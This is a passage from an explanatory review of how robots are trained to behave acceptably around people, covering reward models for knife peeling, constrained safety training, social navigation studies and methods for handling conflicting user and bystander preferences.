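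One expert then labelled the recordings, giving each half-second one of the six thickness categories and each whole peel a score from 0 to 9, where 9 meant long and thin. The whole-peel score captured breaks and rough patches that the half-second labels missed. On apples, the ideal thickness earned 1.0 and slightly too thick earned 0.8. Too thin and clearly too thick both earned 0.3, and excessive thickness earned nothing, as did moments when the label didn't apply. Converted to a scale from 0 to 1, the two labels combine into one reward:

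$$r = \begin{cases} R_{\text{thickness}} & \text{if } R_{\text{thickness}} < 0.1 \\ \alpha R_{\text{thickness}} + (1 - \alpha) R_{\text{peel}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The researchers set $\alpha$ to 0.85 for apples and 0.75 for potatoes. If an apple peel scored 5 out of 9, which converts to 0.5, a half-second of peeling at the ideal thickness gets 0.85 × 1.0 + 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.925. A half-second of peeling too thinly gets 0.33, and a half-second at excessive thickness gets 0, however good the rest of the peel was.

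A small reward model learned to predict $r$ from the policy's representation of the scene and the recorded movement. Because it learned from scores, it minimised squared error and did not need the Bradley-Terry formula. On recordings not used in training, its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the expert's labels (1 means the same order), and it put more than 90% of pairs in the right order.

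Lin and colleagues then froze the imitation policy and trained a second network to add a correction to each of its movements. Each moment in the recordings got a weight that depended on its reward:

$$w_t = \frac{e^{\beta r_t}}{\text{average of } e^{\beta r}}$$

In this formula a larger $\beta$ makes the reward count for more. If the only two moments had rewards of 0.925 and 0.33, and $\beta$ were 3, their weights would be 1.71 and 0.29. The correction network minimised

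$$\text{average of } w_t \big\lVert a_t^{\text{res}} - (a_t - a_t^{\text{base}}) \big\rVert^2 \;+\; \lambda \cdot \text{average of } \lVert a_t^{\text{res}} \rVert^2$$

Here $a_t$ is the movement the person made, $a_t^{\text{base}}$ is what the frozen policy would have done and $a_t^{\text{res}}$ is the correction. The first term pulls the correction towards the difference between the person's movement and the policy's, more strongly at moments with higher rewards. The second keeps corrections small. Suppose the person pressed the knife one millimetre deeper than the policy would have, and $\lambda$ is 0.5. A moment with weight 1.71 would by itself give a correction of 0.77 millimetres, and one with weight 0.29 would give 0.37 millimetres.

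The table shows the results of five trials per condition. A peel counted as a success if it scored more than 3 out of 9.

| Training | Apples: success | Apples: average score | Potatoes: success | Potatoes: average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 60% | 3.8 | 80% | 5.9 |
| Correction, both rewards | 100% | 7.1 | 100% | 7.3 |
| Correction, thickness only | 40% | 3.8 | 60% | 4.0 |
| Correction, whole-peel score only | 0% | 1.4 | 60% | 4.4 |
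| Both rewards, best moments only | 0% | 1.0 | 80% | 5.2 |
| Both rewards, no separate correction | 0% | 1.2 | 40% | 3.0 |

Training on either reward alone gave lower success rates than no further training. The whole-peel score probably failed because it gives every moment in a peel the same reward, so the weights don't distinguish the half-second when the knife slipped from the rest of the peel. A reward based on thickness alone doesn't measure whether the peel held together. The weaker methods all did badly on apples because apples are slippery and curved, and their skin leaves little room for error.

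A version that weighted movements by estimated advantage failed in all ten trials. This seems to contradict what Physical Intelligence found, but Lin and colleagues had only a few hundred short strokes, which may have been too few to estimate advantages well.

With only five trials, a policy that succeeds 60% of the time would still have about an 8% chance of succeeding in all five, and one that succeeds 80% of the time would have a 33% chance. The rise in the apples' average score from 3.8 to 7.1 is more convincing than the change in success rate. All the labels came from one expert, so the correlation of 0.85 measures agreement with that person, and a cook who doesn't mind a thick peel might rank the results differently. The researchers also set the reward tables and weights by hand for each type of produce. The correction can only move the policy towards things the demonstrator did, which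 keeps the knife predictable but prevents the robot from learning a better stroke than those in the recordings.

### Limits that a reward can't override

Every method so far lets the robot trade one goal against another. Suppose a reward gives one point for delivering a drink a minute sooner and takes away 20 points for hitting someone. If rushing saves a minute and carries a 1% chance of a collision, the expected penalty is only 0.2 points, so the robot rushes. Raising the penalty to 200 points would stop it in this case, but the developer would have to guess the right penalty for every case, and a very high one can keep the robot from moving near people at all.

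Constrained training separates the two. The developer chooses a budget $d$ for some cost, such as collisions, and looks for the policy with the highest reward that stays within it:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}[\text{reward}] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[\text{cost}] \le d$$

The usual method subtracts $\lambda \times \text{cost}$ from the reward and adjusts $\lambda$ automatically, raising it when the average cost is over a set limit and lowering it when the cost is under. *SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used constrained reinforcement learning to train VLAs for simulated robots that move around and handle objects. It first elicited a wide range of unsafe behaviour so that training would cover it. According to Papernotes' *SafeVLA*, an outside summary of the study, the cost of safety violations fell by 83.58% and task performance rose by 3.85%.

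The remaining violations matter, though, because the budget applies to an average. A robot that brushes against someone in every attempt could have the same average cost as one that does no harm 99 times and then hits someone hard. *ShieldVLA* (2026) reports that penalties on expected cost often leave some violations or make the robot too cautious. It instead trains a network to estimate whether the robot can still avoid an unsafe state. When it can, the robot is trained to increase the reward. Close to danger, it is trained only to recover. Across five benchmarks, this method cut the cost of violations by 57% on average compared with SafeVLA and raised the success rate by 0.13. The safety scores came from a VLM using a written rubric, so training would not have penalised a danger that the VLM missed.

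Training can make violations rare, but the policy still chooses the movement. *VLSA* (2025) therefore objects to relying on reinforcement learning alone, and adds a separate layer that enforces explicit constraints while the robot is running. The policy can propose any movement, and the layer changes those that would break a constraint.

A requirement belongs in such a layer, or in the motor controller, if a sensor can measure it reliably and no benefit to the task would justify breaking it. Limits on force against a person and on speed within reach of one meet both conditions. Gentleness below the force limit belongs in the reward, because the right amount depends on the person and the object, and people may accept slightly less gentle handling if it means their dinner arrives hot. Rudeness can't be a hard limit at present because no sensor detects it. Some requirements need both a hard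 limit and a reward. A hospital might cap a robot's speed near patients at half a metre per second, then use patients' judgements to train how it slows down, because a robot that brakes sharply at the boundary could stay within the cap and still frighten people.

Developers also need to design a safe response for when the robot reaches a hard limit. An arm wiping a table can just stop, but a robot helping someone out of a chair could cause a fall if it froze halfway, so it needs a fallback such as lowering the person slowly. The policy should train with the limits switched on. Otherwise it may learn movements that the controller then cuts short, and stopping a pour at the wrong moment can spill more than pouring fast.

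## Training robots to move among people

Social navigation means moving through a shared space in a way that people find acceptable, for example by slowing gently near a patient. It is a useful case for norm training because the robot mostly chooses only where to go and how fast, but many of those choices affect bystanders. Several research teams say they have trained robots to do this well, but they mean different things by that. Some systems learn from people's judgements, and others from psychology experiments, labelled street pictures or a formula.

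### Learning from people's judgements

Earlier systems often learned from a short reward written by hand. Wang, Wang and Min (2022), in *Feedback-efficient Active Preference Learning for Socially Aware Robot Navigation*, give a typical one:

$$R_t = \begin{cases} -0.25 & \text{if the robot hits something} \\ -0.1 + d_t/2 & \text{if it is within 0.2 metres of a person} \\ 1 & \text{if it reaches the goal} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

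Here $d_t$ is the distance to the person in metres. A robot that passes 25 centimetres from someone receives no penalty, even if it has just cut between two people who were talking. Robots also learned odd behaviours that scored well, such as repeatedly turning through 180 degrees to stay clear of people. Wang and colleagues replaced this formula with a reward model trained on pairwise comparisons of short trajectory segments. To save the raters' time, the system showed them the pairs whose outcome it could predict with the least certainty.

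In *PREDILECT*, Holk, Marta and Leite (2024) tried to bring in the bystander's point of view. They showed 40 online workers videos of a simulated Pepper robot moving past three people, and asked the workers to imagine being those people. Each worker made 20 choices, based on their comfort and on how well the robot reached its goal. Half of the workers could also explain their choices in writing.

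GPT-4 turned each explanation into a feature, a verdict and a level. If a worker liked a clip because the robot moved slowly, the result was "speed, positive, low". The software then found the slowest stretch of that clip and raised its reward. GPT-4 picked the right feature about 86% of the time and the right verdict 77%, but in about 12% of cases it named a feature the worker hadn't mentioned. A newer model would probably make fewer of these mistakes.

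When the researchers used only the explanations about safety, the robot learned to keep further from people than one trained on choices alone. This shows written reasons can steer a policy, although the researchers decided which reasons to keep and didn't ask anyone to rate the trained robot.

Seneviratne, An and colleagues (2025), in *HALO*, asked simpler questions about many more moments. Annotators answered five yes-or-no questions about some 107,000 frames from a robot's camera, recorded while a person drove the robot around a university campus: whether the robot could turn left, turn right, slow down or speed up, and whether it was in danger or behaving badly. Each answer carried over to later frames until the scene changed. The researchers added about 100 short recordings of robots heading for a collision or doing something else unsafe.

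For each frame, the software made a grid of possible speeds and turns. It ranked them by how close they were to what the driver did, and adjusted the ranking towards the directions the annotator had marked as open. If the annotator had flagged danger, a slower, sharper turn replaced the driver's action at the top. The reward model then learned from the whole ranking through the Plackett-Luce formula, which extends the Bradley-Terry model to more than two options. For three actions, it is

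$$P(A \succ B \succ C) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B} + e^{r_C}} \times \frac{e^{r_B}}{e^{r_B} + e^{r_C}}$$

If actions A, B and C have scores of 2, 1 and 0, A comes first with probability 0.67 and B then beats C with probability 0.73, so the order A, B, C has a probability of 0.49. A few yes-or-no answers can therefore rank dozens of actions. But four of the five questions are about what the robot can do, rather than what would be considerate. Much of the courtesy in HALO's reward probably comes from the person who drove the robot.

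Comparisons can also come from people who are already supervising a robot. In *From Imitation to Alignment*, He, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a policy called FlowPilot on 300 hours of driving by people remotely operating 281 pavement robots. They then let the policy drive while an operator watched its planned path and took over if the plan looked unsafe or inconsiderate. Each takeover produced a comparison that ranked the operator's path above the robot's.

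Training made the robot more likely to choose the kind of path the operator chose and less likely to choose the kind it had planned. He and colleagues did not train the part of the network that draws the exact path to avoid the rejected one, because similar paths might have been fine. This stage used about 13,000 frames, or 11 minutes at 20 frames a second. In some frames, the correction came from a planning algorithm in a simulator instead of a person.

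The extra training improved the researchers' measure of real-world robustness by 40.0% and their measure of social compliance by 52.1%. These are large gains from so little data, but they don't come only from better courtesy. This stage was partly meant to adapt a general policy to a particular robot's steering and camera, so some takeovers probably corrected clumsy driving. The operator also judges from a distance and may not notice a pedestrian who steps into the road to let the robot by.

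### Learning from a model of discomfort

Kou, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *RLSLM*, collected no judgements for training. They took a formula for social discomfort that Zhou and colleagues had fitted to behavioural experiments in 2022, and used it as part of the reward. The discomfort between a robot and a person at distance $d$ is

$$F = \frac{I_{\text{robot}} \times I_{\text{person}}}{d^2}$$

Each $I$ depends on the size of a human body and on which way that party is facing. Halving the distance quadruples the discomfort. With the fitted values, $I_{\text{person}}$ is about 1.48 directly in front of someone and 1.04 directly behind. If the robot's heading relative to the person is the same in both cases, the predicted discomfort is the same one metre behind someone as 1.19 metres in front. The hand-written reward above does not distinguish between being in front of someone and being behind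 them.

At every step the robot gains reward for getting closer to its goal, loses a fixed amount for the energy used, and loses the total discomfort multiplied by a weight $\sigma$. With $\sigma = 0$ it took the shortest path, and larger values produced wider detours. Kou and colleagues used 0.5 and considered the robot overly cautious at 2.0. When they removed the part of the formula that depends on where people are facing, the simulated robot passed in front of the person in 23 of 42 test scenes, compared with five with the full formula.

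The researchers then tested the paths on 30 students and staff in virtual reality. Each person stood still in 150 trials while a virtual figure walked past them, with footsteps that got louder as it approached. They rated each pass from 1 to 5. Paths from the new method averaged 4.21, 1.12 points higher than the better of two rule-based methods.

This is one of the few experiments in which the person giving the rating was also the one being passed. The gap is large, but the two older methods date from 2009 and 2011. The scale also mixed comfort with good route planning, since a 4 meant "polite and efficient". Participants never had to walk anywhere, and a virtual figure with human footsteps may feel different from a 50-kilogram machine on wheels.

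### Learning where robots may walk

*SocialNav* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2025), from Alibaba's mapping company Amap, focuses on where a robot may go. Annotators outlined the areas where law and custom allow pedestrians to walk, producing 1.2 million training examples. Pavements, crossings and public squares counted as permitted, while lawns, flower beds and cycle lanes did not. A VLM also wrote 825,000 step-by-step explanations of navigation decisions. The team trained the policy on this material and on millions of example routes, then trained it further in a simulated city with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method.

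The main part of the reward compares the robot's average distance from forbidden ground, $\bar d$, with that of an expert route:

$$R_{\text{social}} = \frac{2}{1 + e^{-(\bar d - \bar d_{\text{expert}})/0.5}}$$

A robot receives a reward of 1.0 for keeping as far away as the expert, 1.46 for staying half a metre farther away, and 0.54 for coming half a metre closer. Other terms reward smoothness, progress and similarity to the expert's route. The map used to calculate $\bar d$ records types of ground, not pedestrians, so a robot could receive a high social reward while walking between two friends in conversation.

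Guo and colleagues tested the policy on 180 simulated trips. A trip succeeded if the robot got within three metres of its goal with fewer than three collisions. Distance compliance is the share of the route that was on permitted ground, and time compliance is the share of time spent there. Path efficiency is the length of the shortest route divided by the length of the route taken. A failed trip scores zero on all three measures. In the table, "social data" means the outlined ground, the written explanations and a set of general questions about images.

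| Training | Success | Distance compliance | Time compliance | Path efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, no social data | 82.2 | 69.8 | 68.2 | 77.8 |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 80.0 | 68.1 | 66.9 | 78.9 |
| Imitation with social data | 84.4 | 78.2 | 78.4 | 79.4 |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 86.1 | 82.5 | 82.9 | 77.4 |
| As above, but without the social reward | 84.7 | 61.4 | 62.1 | 78.5 |

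With the social data, reinforcement learning raised both compliance measures by more than four points and lowered path efficiency by two. Without those data, it lowered compliance. Guo and colleagues conclude that a policy must learn something about social rules before reinforcement learning can improve its compliance with them.

Because failed trips count as zero, dividing compliance by the success rate gives the average for successful trips alone. Without the social data, successful trips stayed on permitted ground for about 85% of the distance both before and after reinforcement learning, so the drop in the table came from four extra failures. With the social data, the figure rose from 92.7% to 95.8%. Reinforcement learning therefore improved conduct only when the policy had the social data, but the evidence that it did harm without them is weak.

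Without the social reward (last row), successful trips were on permitted ground for only about 72% of the distance, well below the level reached by imitation alone. The rewards for progress, smoothness and copying an expert had undone some of the good behaviour that the policy had learned by imitation.

The same division gives a rough idea of how much farther the robot walks to comply. For a trip whose shortest route is 100 metres, the policy trained by imitation alone would walk about 106 metres, with nearly eight of them on forbidden ground. After reinforcement learning, it would walk about 111 metres, with fewer than five on forbidden ground. Walking five more metres to avoid three metres of flower bed or cycle lane seems worthwhile for a delivery, but it might not seem so to a person with a sore knee who is following a guide robot.

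### Learning from written answers

Another group of systems learns from written advice about pictures. In *E-SocialNav*, Xiao, Song and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on 265 images from first-person recordings, each with human answers to questions such as what the robot should do next. They then trained it further with DPO, using the human answer as the preferred one and a version with some of its facts changed as the rejected one.

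Nobody compared the two answers in a pair. In one pair, the human answer was to continue straight at a moderate speed and the altered answer was to stop and wait. Training treated waiting as the worse choice, although the annotator had never said it would be rude or wrong.

On 60 test images, the finished model named the same action as the annotator 55% of the time. The figure was 43% before DPO, 45% for GPT-4o and 42% for an unspecified version of Claude. These gaps are six to eight images, so they could easily be due to chance. GPT-4o's result is also a poor indication of how the general models of late 2026 would perform. Requiring an exact match is strict when several actions would be acceptable. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that annotators tend to be cautious and that no single social standard fits every situation. They left user studies for later and did not test the model on a robot.

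*SocialNav-MoE* (Kawabata, Zhang and Xiao, 2025) used reinforcement learning on the same collection of images. It rewarded the model according to how similar its answer was in meaning to the annotator's, as measured by another language model. Unlike an exact match, this gives partial credit for a differently worded answer. But "turn left slowly" and "turn right slowly" are very similar sentences, so the reward could give credit for a turn in the wrong direction, which could cause a collision.

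### Learning from rules

Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026) call their method in *SPLC* social preference learning. It trains a reward model on pairs of trajectory segments with the Bradley-Terry formula, much as RLHF does, but the labels come from a program rather than a person. The program applies three criteria to 2,000 pairs from a simulator and assigns each pair a target probability that the first segment is better.

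Collisions come first. If only one segment contains a collision with a pedestrian, the other gets 0.9 and the one with the collision gets 0.1. If the segments are equal in that respect, the program compares how much closer the robot got to its goal. The segment with more progress gets about 0.7 and the other about 0.3. Time spent in a pedestrian's danger zone then shifts these numbers by

$$\alpha = 0.1 \tanh\!\left(\frac{\mu_0 - \mu_1}{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\min}}\right)$$

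where $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$ are the shares of each segment that the robot spent in a danger zone, and the denominator is the range of that share in the data. The fraction can't exceed 1, and $\tanh(1)$ is about 0.76, so the shift is never more than about 0.08.

Suppose that in segment A the robot gets 1.5 metres closer to its goal but spends the whole time in someone's danger zone. In segment B it gets 1.4 metres closer and never enters one. The program subtracts 0.076 from A's 0.7, leaving 0.62 for A and 0.38 for B. The label still favours A, and would do so by the same margin if A were only a centimetre ahead. Consideration for people can decide the label only when progress is exactly equal.

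The trained reward model probably gives closeness to people slightly more weight than the rule does. A neural network tends to smooth over such a sharp boundary, so closeness should have some influence when two segments make nearly the same progress. Even so, calling the result a social preference is misleading. Judging such a claim requires knowing who or what chose between the options and how much a considerate choice could change the label.

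Chen and colleagues compared their reward with a hand-written one and one trained on human-labelled preferences, using three training algorithms and 500 simulated trips each. Their reward had the highest success rate with all three algorithms. With the algorithm on which all the rewards worked well, it succeeded on 94.6% of trips, against 93.2% for the human-labelled reward, a difference of seven trips. The researchers attribute the weaker results from human labels to the annotators' subjectivity. But they measured only success, collisions, timeouts and travel time, which are close to what their own rule ranks first. The annotators may have been labelling for comfort, which the test didn't measure.

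Rules can also give more weight to distance. *Think When It Matters* (Ahmadi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2026) used a reward that penalises a robot for crossing a person's predicted path and for coming within two metres of anyone, with a larger penalty the closer it gets. The system, HUMA, also hands control to a VLM when the robot has spent too much time close to people.

In one set of simulated buildings, HUMA stayed more than a metre from everyone 93.0% of the time and hit someone in 20.8% of trips. A*, a classical route planner, kept that distance 92.0% of the time but hit someone in 54.0% of trips. A robot is usually far from people, so averaging its distance score over the whole trip hides most of the moments when it gets too close or hits someone.

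HUMA's main results also depend on the simulator freezing for the roughly 2.4 seconds the VLM takes to respond. In a second set of buildings, more realistic timing raised the share of trips with a collision from 34.5% to 40.2%.

### Tests with physical robots

PREDILECT, RLSLM and the two systems trained on written answers have not moved a physical robot in these studies. The others have, with very different amounts of evidence:

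| System | Robot and setting | What the researchers report |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | A mobile robot moving among people | A user study with ten people |
| HALO | Clearpath Husky, three places with pedestrians | Success, path length and closeness to a human-driven path, ten trials per place |
| SocialNav | Unitree Go2 robot dog at a crossing, an office park and a shopping mall | Success, 20 trials per place |
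| FlowPilot | Delivery robot on city pavements | Robustness and social compliance |
| SPLC | TurtleBot4 with five pedestrians | One demonstration |
| HUMA | Mirokaï humanoid with one person | A demonstration that relied on external motion-capture cameras |

SocialNav succeeded in 51 of 60 real-world trials, against 37 for the best competing method. This is good evidence that it can navigate busy places. The researchers did not report compliance for these trials, so the figures don't show whether it stayed off flower beds or made anyone step aside.

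HALO's results show how hard it is to find a substitute for asking people. Seneviratne and colleagues used the Fréchet distance to measure how far the robot strayed from a path driven by a person. This is the length of the shortest rope that could join two walkers, one on each path, as they go from start to finish without turning back. In a dimly lit outdoor scene, an ordinary planner with a laser scanner reached the goal every time, with a Fréchet distance of 0.68 metres. When HALO's reward guided the same kind of planner, it reached the goal in seven of ten trials, with a distance of 1.57 metres. Yet the researchers describe the HALO version as more socially aware, because it gave pedestrians more room. If they are right, the robot scored worse on this measure because of behaviour that was better for pedestrians.

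HALO's clearest advantage was in a corridor with glass walls, where a policy trained on its reward succeeded in eight of ten trials. The laser-guided planner and the policies trained on a hand-written reward failed every time. But much of that advantage came from detecting the glass rather than from better social behaviour. The robot also sometimes avoided an obstacle, lost sight of it, and turned back into it, which would be dangerous if the obstacle were a child.

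None of the reported results for HALO, SocialNav, SPLC or HUMA includes the opinions of the people the robot passed. Other studies collect these opinions as ratings, but *Can Causal Models Enhance Robot Navigation?* (2026) points out that researchers mainly use the ratings to evaluate robots or to train models that predict them, not to change how a robot behaves as it moves.

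## Handling people who want different behaviour

Even if a team asked everyone the robot passed, the answers would conflict. Suppose half the people in a corridor want the robot to pass quickly and keep 1.5 metres away. The other half find a fast robot alarming and want it to slow to a crawl, but they don't mind if it then comes within half a metre. The table shows invented scores from each group for each behaviour.

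| How the robot passes | Group 1 | Group 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 metres a second, 1.5 metres away | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| 0.4 metres a second, 0.5 metres away | −1 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.8 metres a second, 1 metre away | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A developer who asks everyone for their ideal speed and distance, then averages the answers, gets the behaviour in the last row, which is too close for the first group and too fast for the second. Averaging the scores instead avoids that compromise but lets a small majority decide everything. If the first group makes up 55% of the raters, the fast pass averages 1.2 and the slow one 0.8, so the robot passes everyone fast and 45% of people dislike it.

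Averaging does less harm when people differ on one quality and would accept something in between. It fails here because speed and distance are linked. *Assessing pedestrian responses to autonomous and personal mobility robots* found the same link in recordings of real crowds. In light and medium crowds, the closest distance between pedestrians and a robot grew by about 0.4 metres for each extra metre per second of robot speed.

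The remedy depends on why people disagree. If their personal tastes differ, the robot can adapt to each person. If cultures or other groups differ, the team may have recruited raters from only one of them. If the robot's user and a bystander want different things at the same moment, no personal setting can satisfy both.

### Adapting to one person

The simplest way to personalise a robot is to tell it what you want. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-PeRM*, tested whether VLAs act on such requests in simulation. In one task the robot puts a mug on a table, and the user may also want it to avoid part of the table, turn the handle outwards, or protect the table's surface, which means using a coaster. The benchmark has 37 preferences of this kind and 312 tasks. It measures task success and preference satisfaction separately:

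$$\text{satisfaction} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[\text{task } n \text{ succeeded}] \times d_n, \qquad d_n \in \{0, \tfrac14, \tfrac34, 1\}$$

Here $d_n$ is the grade for how well attempt $n$ met the preference. The best of six models, π0.5, completed 97.6% of tasks when no preference was given. When the preference was about how to perform a skill, such as picking up a mug by its handle, π0.5 completed every task but scored only 25% for satisfaction. That is the score it would get if every attempt earned the lowest mark above zero, so it was probably ignoring the preference. When the preference called for a different object or destination, its success rate fell to 19%.

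Training on demonstrations of the preferences raised satisfaction to 82%, but only to 28% when the same task and preference appeared in a new layout. After learning two preferences separately, a policy satisfied both at once in 25% of attempts. When a preference contradicted the task, the policy followed the task 33% of the time, the preference 29%, and neither 38%. The benchmark covers only preferences that people can put into words and a program can score, and it includes no tests on physical robots.

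Words are also a coarse control. A policy trained on the labels "gentle" and "firm" may not know what to do with "a bit more firmly". Robledo, Torres Galaz and colleagues (2026), in *TacStyle*, separate the task from the style, which they represent as a single number, $z$. One network works out $z$ from a whole demonstration, and the policy learns to reproduce the demonstration's movements given that number. The training loss, averaged over the demonstrations, is

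$$-\log \pi(a \mid s, z_i) + \lambda\big(|z_i - z_j| - \beta\, d(\xi_i, \xi_j)\big)^2$$

The second term makes the gap between two style numbers proportional to $d$, the average difference between the robot's states in demonstrations $\xi_i$ and $\xi_j$. The scale factor $\beta$ is learned, and $\lambda$ sets this term's weight. If the firmest wipe has a $z$ of 0 and the lightest a $z$ of 1, a wipe a quarter of the way from firmest to lightest should get about 0.25. People only need to label the two extremes. A language model then converts requests into numbers, moving $z$ by 10–20% of the range for "slightly more" and 30–40% for "much more".

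Robledo and colleagues tested this on a simulated wiping task, using 30 demonstrations, and on a real arm that helped a person fold a T-shirt, using 15. Their method, TacStyle, came closest to the requested style on both tasks. Policies that took the words directly did about as well only when every style in the training data had labels. They also produced similar tightness whether the request was for a tighter or a looser fold, while TacStyle moved step by step in the right direction. A language model wrote all the requests, and real people's requests may be vaguer. A single number also can't represent a request such as "firmly but slowly".

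Some styles, such as a playful walk for a robot dog, are easier to recognise than to describe. In *Efficiently Generating Expressive Quadruped Behaviors via Language-Guided Preference Learning*, Clark, Hejna and Sadigh (2025) have GPT-4 turn a description into several candidate walks, each defined by five numbers that set the speed, the body tilt and which of three gaits to use. The user watches the candidates and ranks them, and the software finds the five numbers that best fit the ranking under the Bradley-Terry model. The robot's walking policy can already follow any such numbers, so it needs no retraining.

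In one study, five people each described two behaviours of their own and ranked four candidates for each. They rated the results 5.5 out of 7 on average, against 4.0 for ranking random candidates and 3.9 for using the language model's first answer. Letting people correct that answer in words raised its rating only to 4.2. The sample is very small, but the result suggests that showing someone four sensible options is more useful than asking for a better description. Clark and colleagues warn that behaviour with more than five adjustable numbers may take more rankings.

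A user may also want something that no existing setting covers. *ROSETTA* (Srivastava, Wang and colleagues) uses language models to write a new reward in code after each remark. The models first work out what the remark refers to, then divide the desired behaviour into stages, and finally write the code. When someone complained that the robot was going too fast, the new code deducted 0.5 from the reward whenever the robot exceeded a speed limit. The system trains policies in simulation on several versions of the reward, and the user picks the result they like best.

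People gave 116 preferences in everyday language, in sequences of two to four, and often changed their minds. They were more satisfied after 86% of the changes. The policies succeeded 87% of the time by the code's definition of success, but that definition could miss what people cared about. One person asked the robot to push a ball next to a bin instead of lifting it there. They preferred a weak push that never reached the target to policies that picked the ball up and succeeded.

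Policies trained this way also worked on a real robot arm, which rearranged cubes with 72.5% success after one remark and 80% after a second. But the test covered only four sequences, and the order of cubes in a stack is more about what the robot should achieve than how it should behave. This approach is also slower than adjusting a style number because it requires retraining after every remark.

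A robot can learn a new user's preferences from less data by building on what earlier users chose. Researchers at the University of Southern California asked 25 people to design signals for a robot that finds lost items. Their software used the behaviours people chose to play, and those they ignored, to learn which differences mattered. It then learned the preferences of 40 new people from 80% less data than methods that had not used those choices.

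### Whose norms the data contain

A robot that gets a head start from earlier users' feedback also picks up their preferences. *Nothing Comes Without Its World* (Arzberger, Buijsman and colleagues, 2024) argues that RLHF for language models can privilege a select few. The people giving feedback may not represent the users, their values remain implicit in the data, and the finished system doesn't adapt to each user's situation. InstructGPT, for example, was trained on feedback from about 40 contractors. The argument is in one way stronger for robots, because a passer-by usually can't change a robot's settings, whereas a chatbot user can ask for a different style.

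The choice of raters could matter because people from different cultures can prefer different distances from a robot. *Cultural differences in how an engagement-seeking robot should approach a group of people* surveyed 181 people in China, the United States and Argentina. They generally wanted the robot to stay out of people's intimate space, but Chinese participants accepted closer approaches than Americans did. The review *Speech-touch integration for affective human–robot interaction* cites an experiment in which Arab and German participants also preferred different distances. A reward trained only on American raters might therefore keep a robot further away than people in China would like.

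But nationality is a weak guide to what any one person wants. In *How Do People Accept Robot in Public Space?*, Zeng, Fechner and colleagues (2026) showed a picture of a cleaning robot to 176 people in Germany and 169 in Japan and asked whether they would accept such robots in their city. The Germans averaged 5.74 out of 7 and the Japanese 5.44. Given how much the answers varied within each country, a randomly chosen German would be more accepting than a randomly chosen Japanese person only about 56% of the time.

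The reasons for acceptance may differ more. In the survey analysis, usefulness and interest directly raised acceptance in Germany, while in Japan trust raised it and fear lowered it. Inferring causes from a single survey is uncertain, but the result suggests that a quieter, slower robot might help in Japan and a visibly useful one in Germany.

Attitudes also depend on the robot's job. *Designing for culturally responsive social robots* cites one study in which Korean parents were less resistant to robot tutors than parents in Japan and Spain. In another, Korean students were more negative than others about robots' social influence.

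Some developers build cultural settings into the robot, as *S.E.A.G.R* (2026) does for a robot that greets people. This is reasonable if someone chooses the setting, but a robot that guesses a person's culture from their appearance would be acting on a stereotype. It is safer to ask people what they prefer. Nigro, O'Connell and colleagues (2024) used an augmented-reality display to show older adults a virtual robot approaching them, and had them indicate when it reached a comfortable distance. Preferences varied within this age group. A team could use group data for the first guess, then correct it with a quick measurement like this one.

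### When the user and a bystander disagree

A robot that adapts perfectly to its user can still treat everyone else badly. *COMMET* (2025) deals with situations where another person is using something the robot needs or tries to give it orders. It gives GPT-4o five examples of the user's past choices, each with an image and a level of urgency. The model then picks the response the user would probably prefer, so the other person's wishes count only as far as the user cares about them.

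Civit, Andriella and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction*, give both people a say. In their example, a robot is testing an older adult's mobility. The caregiver and the older adult disagree about repeating a test. Each option and each reason starts with a strength between 0 and 1. An option's final strength $\sigma$ depends on its starting strength $\tau$ and on $E$, the total strength of the reasons for it minus that of the reasons against it:

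$$\sigma = \begin{cases} \tau + (1-\tau)\dfrac{E^2}{1+E^2} & \text{if } E > 0 \\[2ex] \tau - \tau\dfrac{E^2}{1+E^2} & \text{if } E \le 0 \end{cases}$$

Suppose both options start at 0.5. The caregiver's reason for repeating the test, that the first result looked unreliable, has a strength of 0.6. The older adult's reason for stopping, that they don't feel safe, has a strength of 0.7. Repeating ends at 0.63 and stopping at 0.66, so the robot stops. If its sensors also detected a risk of falling, a reason against repeating with a strength of 0.5, repeating would drop to 0.50.

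Anyone can see why the robot chose as it did, which a single learned reward wouldn't show. But the result depends on the starting strength given to each reason. In the version of the case without the fall risk, the robot would have repeated the test if the caregiver's reason had counted for 0.8 instead of 0.6. Civit and colleagues illustrate the method with a worked case and don't report a trial with patients.

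The robot also has to follow whatever priority people agree on, and the VLMs used in robotics are poor at this. Han, Kim and Jo (2026), in *RobotValues*, generated 8,707 household scenes in which reasonable values conflict. In one, water has spilled in a hallway where a woman is crying, and the robot can clean the floor or comfort her. When given no priority, ten VLMs tended to favour safety and fitting in with people's routines over privacy. When told to prioritise a value that conflicted with their usual choice, they picked a matching action only 13–25% of the time, compared with about 20% for random choice.

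A household that told such a robot to put a guest's privacy first could not rely on it to do so. The models tested were small, mostly two to eight billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the best general models. Training also raised one model's score on these conflicts from 18% to 78%. But a model that follows any stated priority will also follow a user who ranks their own convenience above a guest's privacy.

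### Ways to settle the conflict

One option is to keep separate preferences for separate settings. *Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation* (Sethuraman, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to turn users' remarks into written rules tied to a room, its lighting and whether people are present. As the robot moves, a vision-language model describes the scene, and a language model converts the relevant rules into weights for four goals: an efficient route, distance from objects, distance from people, and speed. A single navigation policy can follow any set of weights.

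They tried this on a Toyota robot in an office, a home kitchen and a supermarket, with five runs for each condition. Asking the robot to keep away from people increased its average distance from them in all three places. In the kitchen, that distance rose from 1.42 to 2.01 metres. Asking for efficiency in the kitchen shortened the route from 3.26 to 2.96 metres, but the robot's average speed fell from 0.24 to 0.09 metres a second. By those averages, the trip took about 33 seconds instead of 14.

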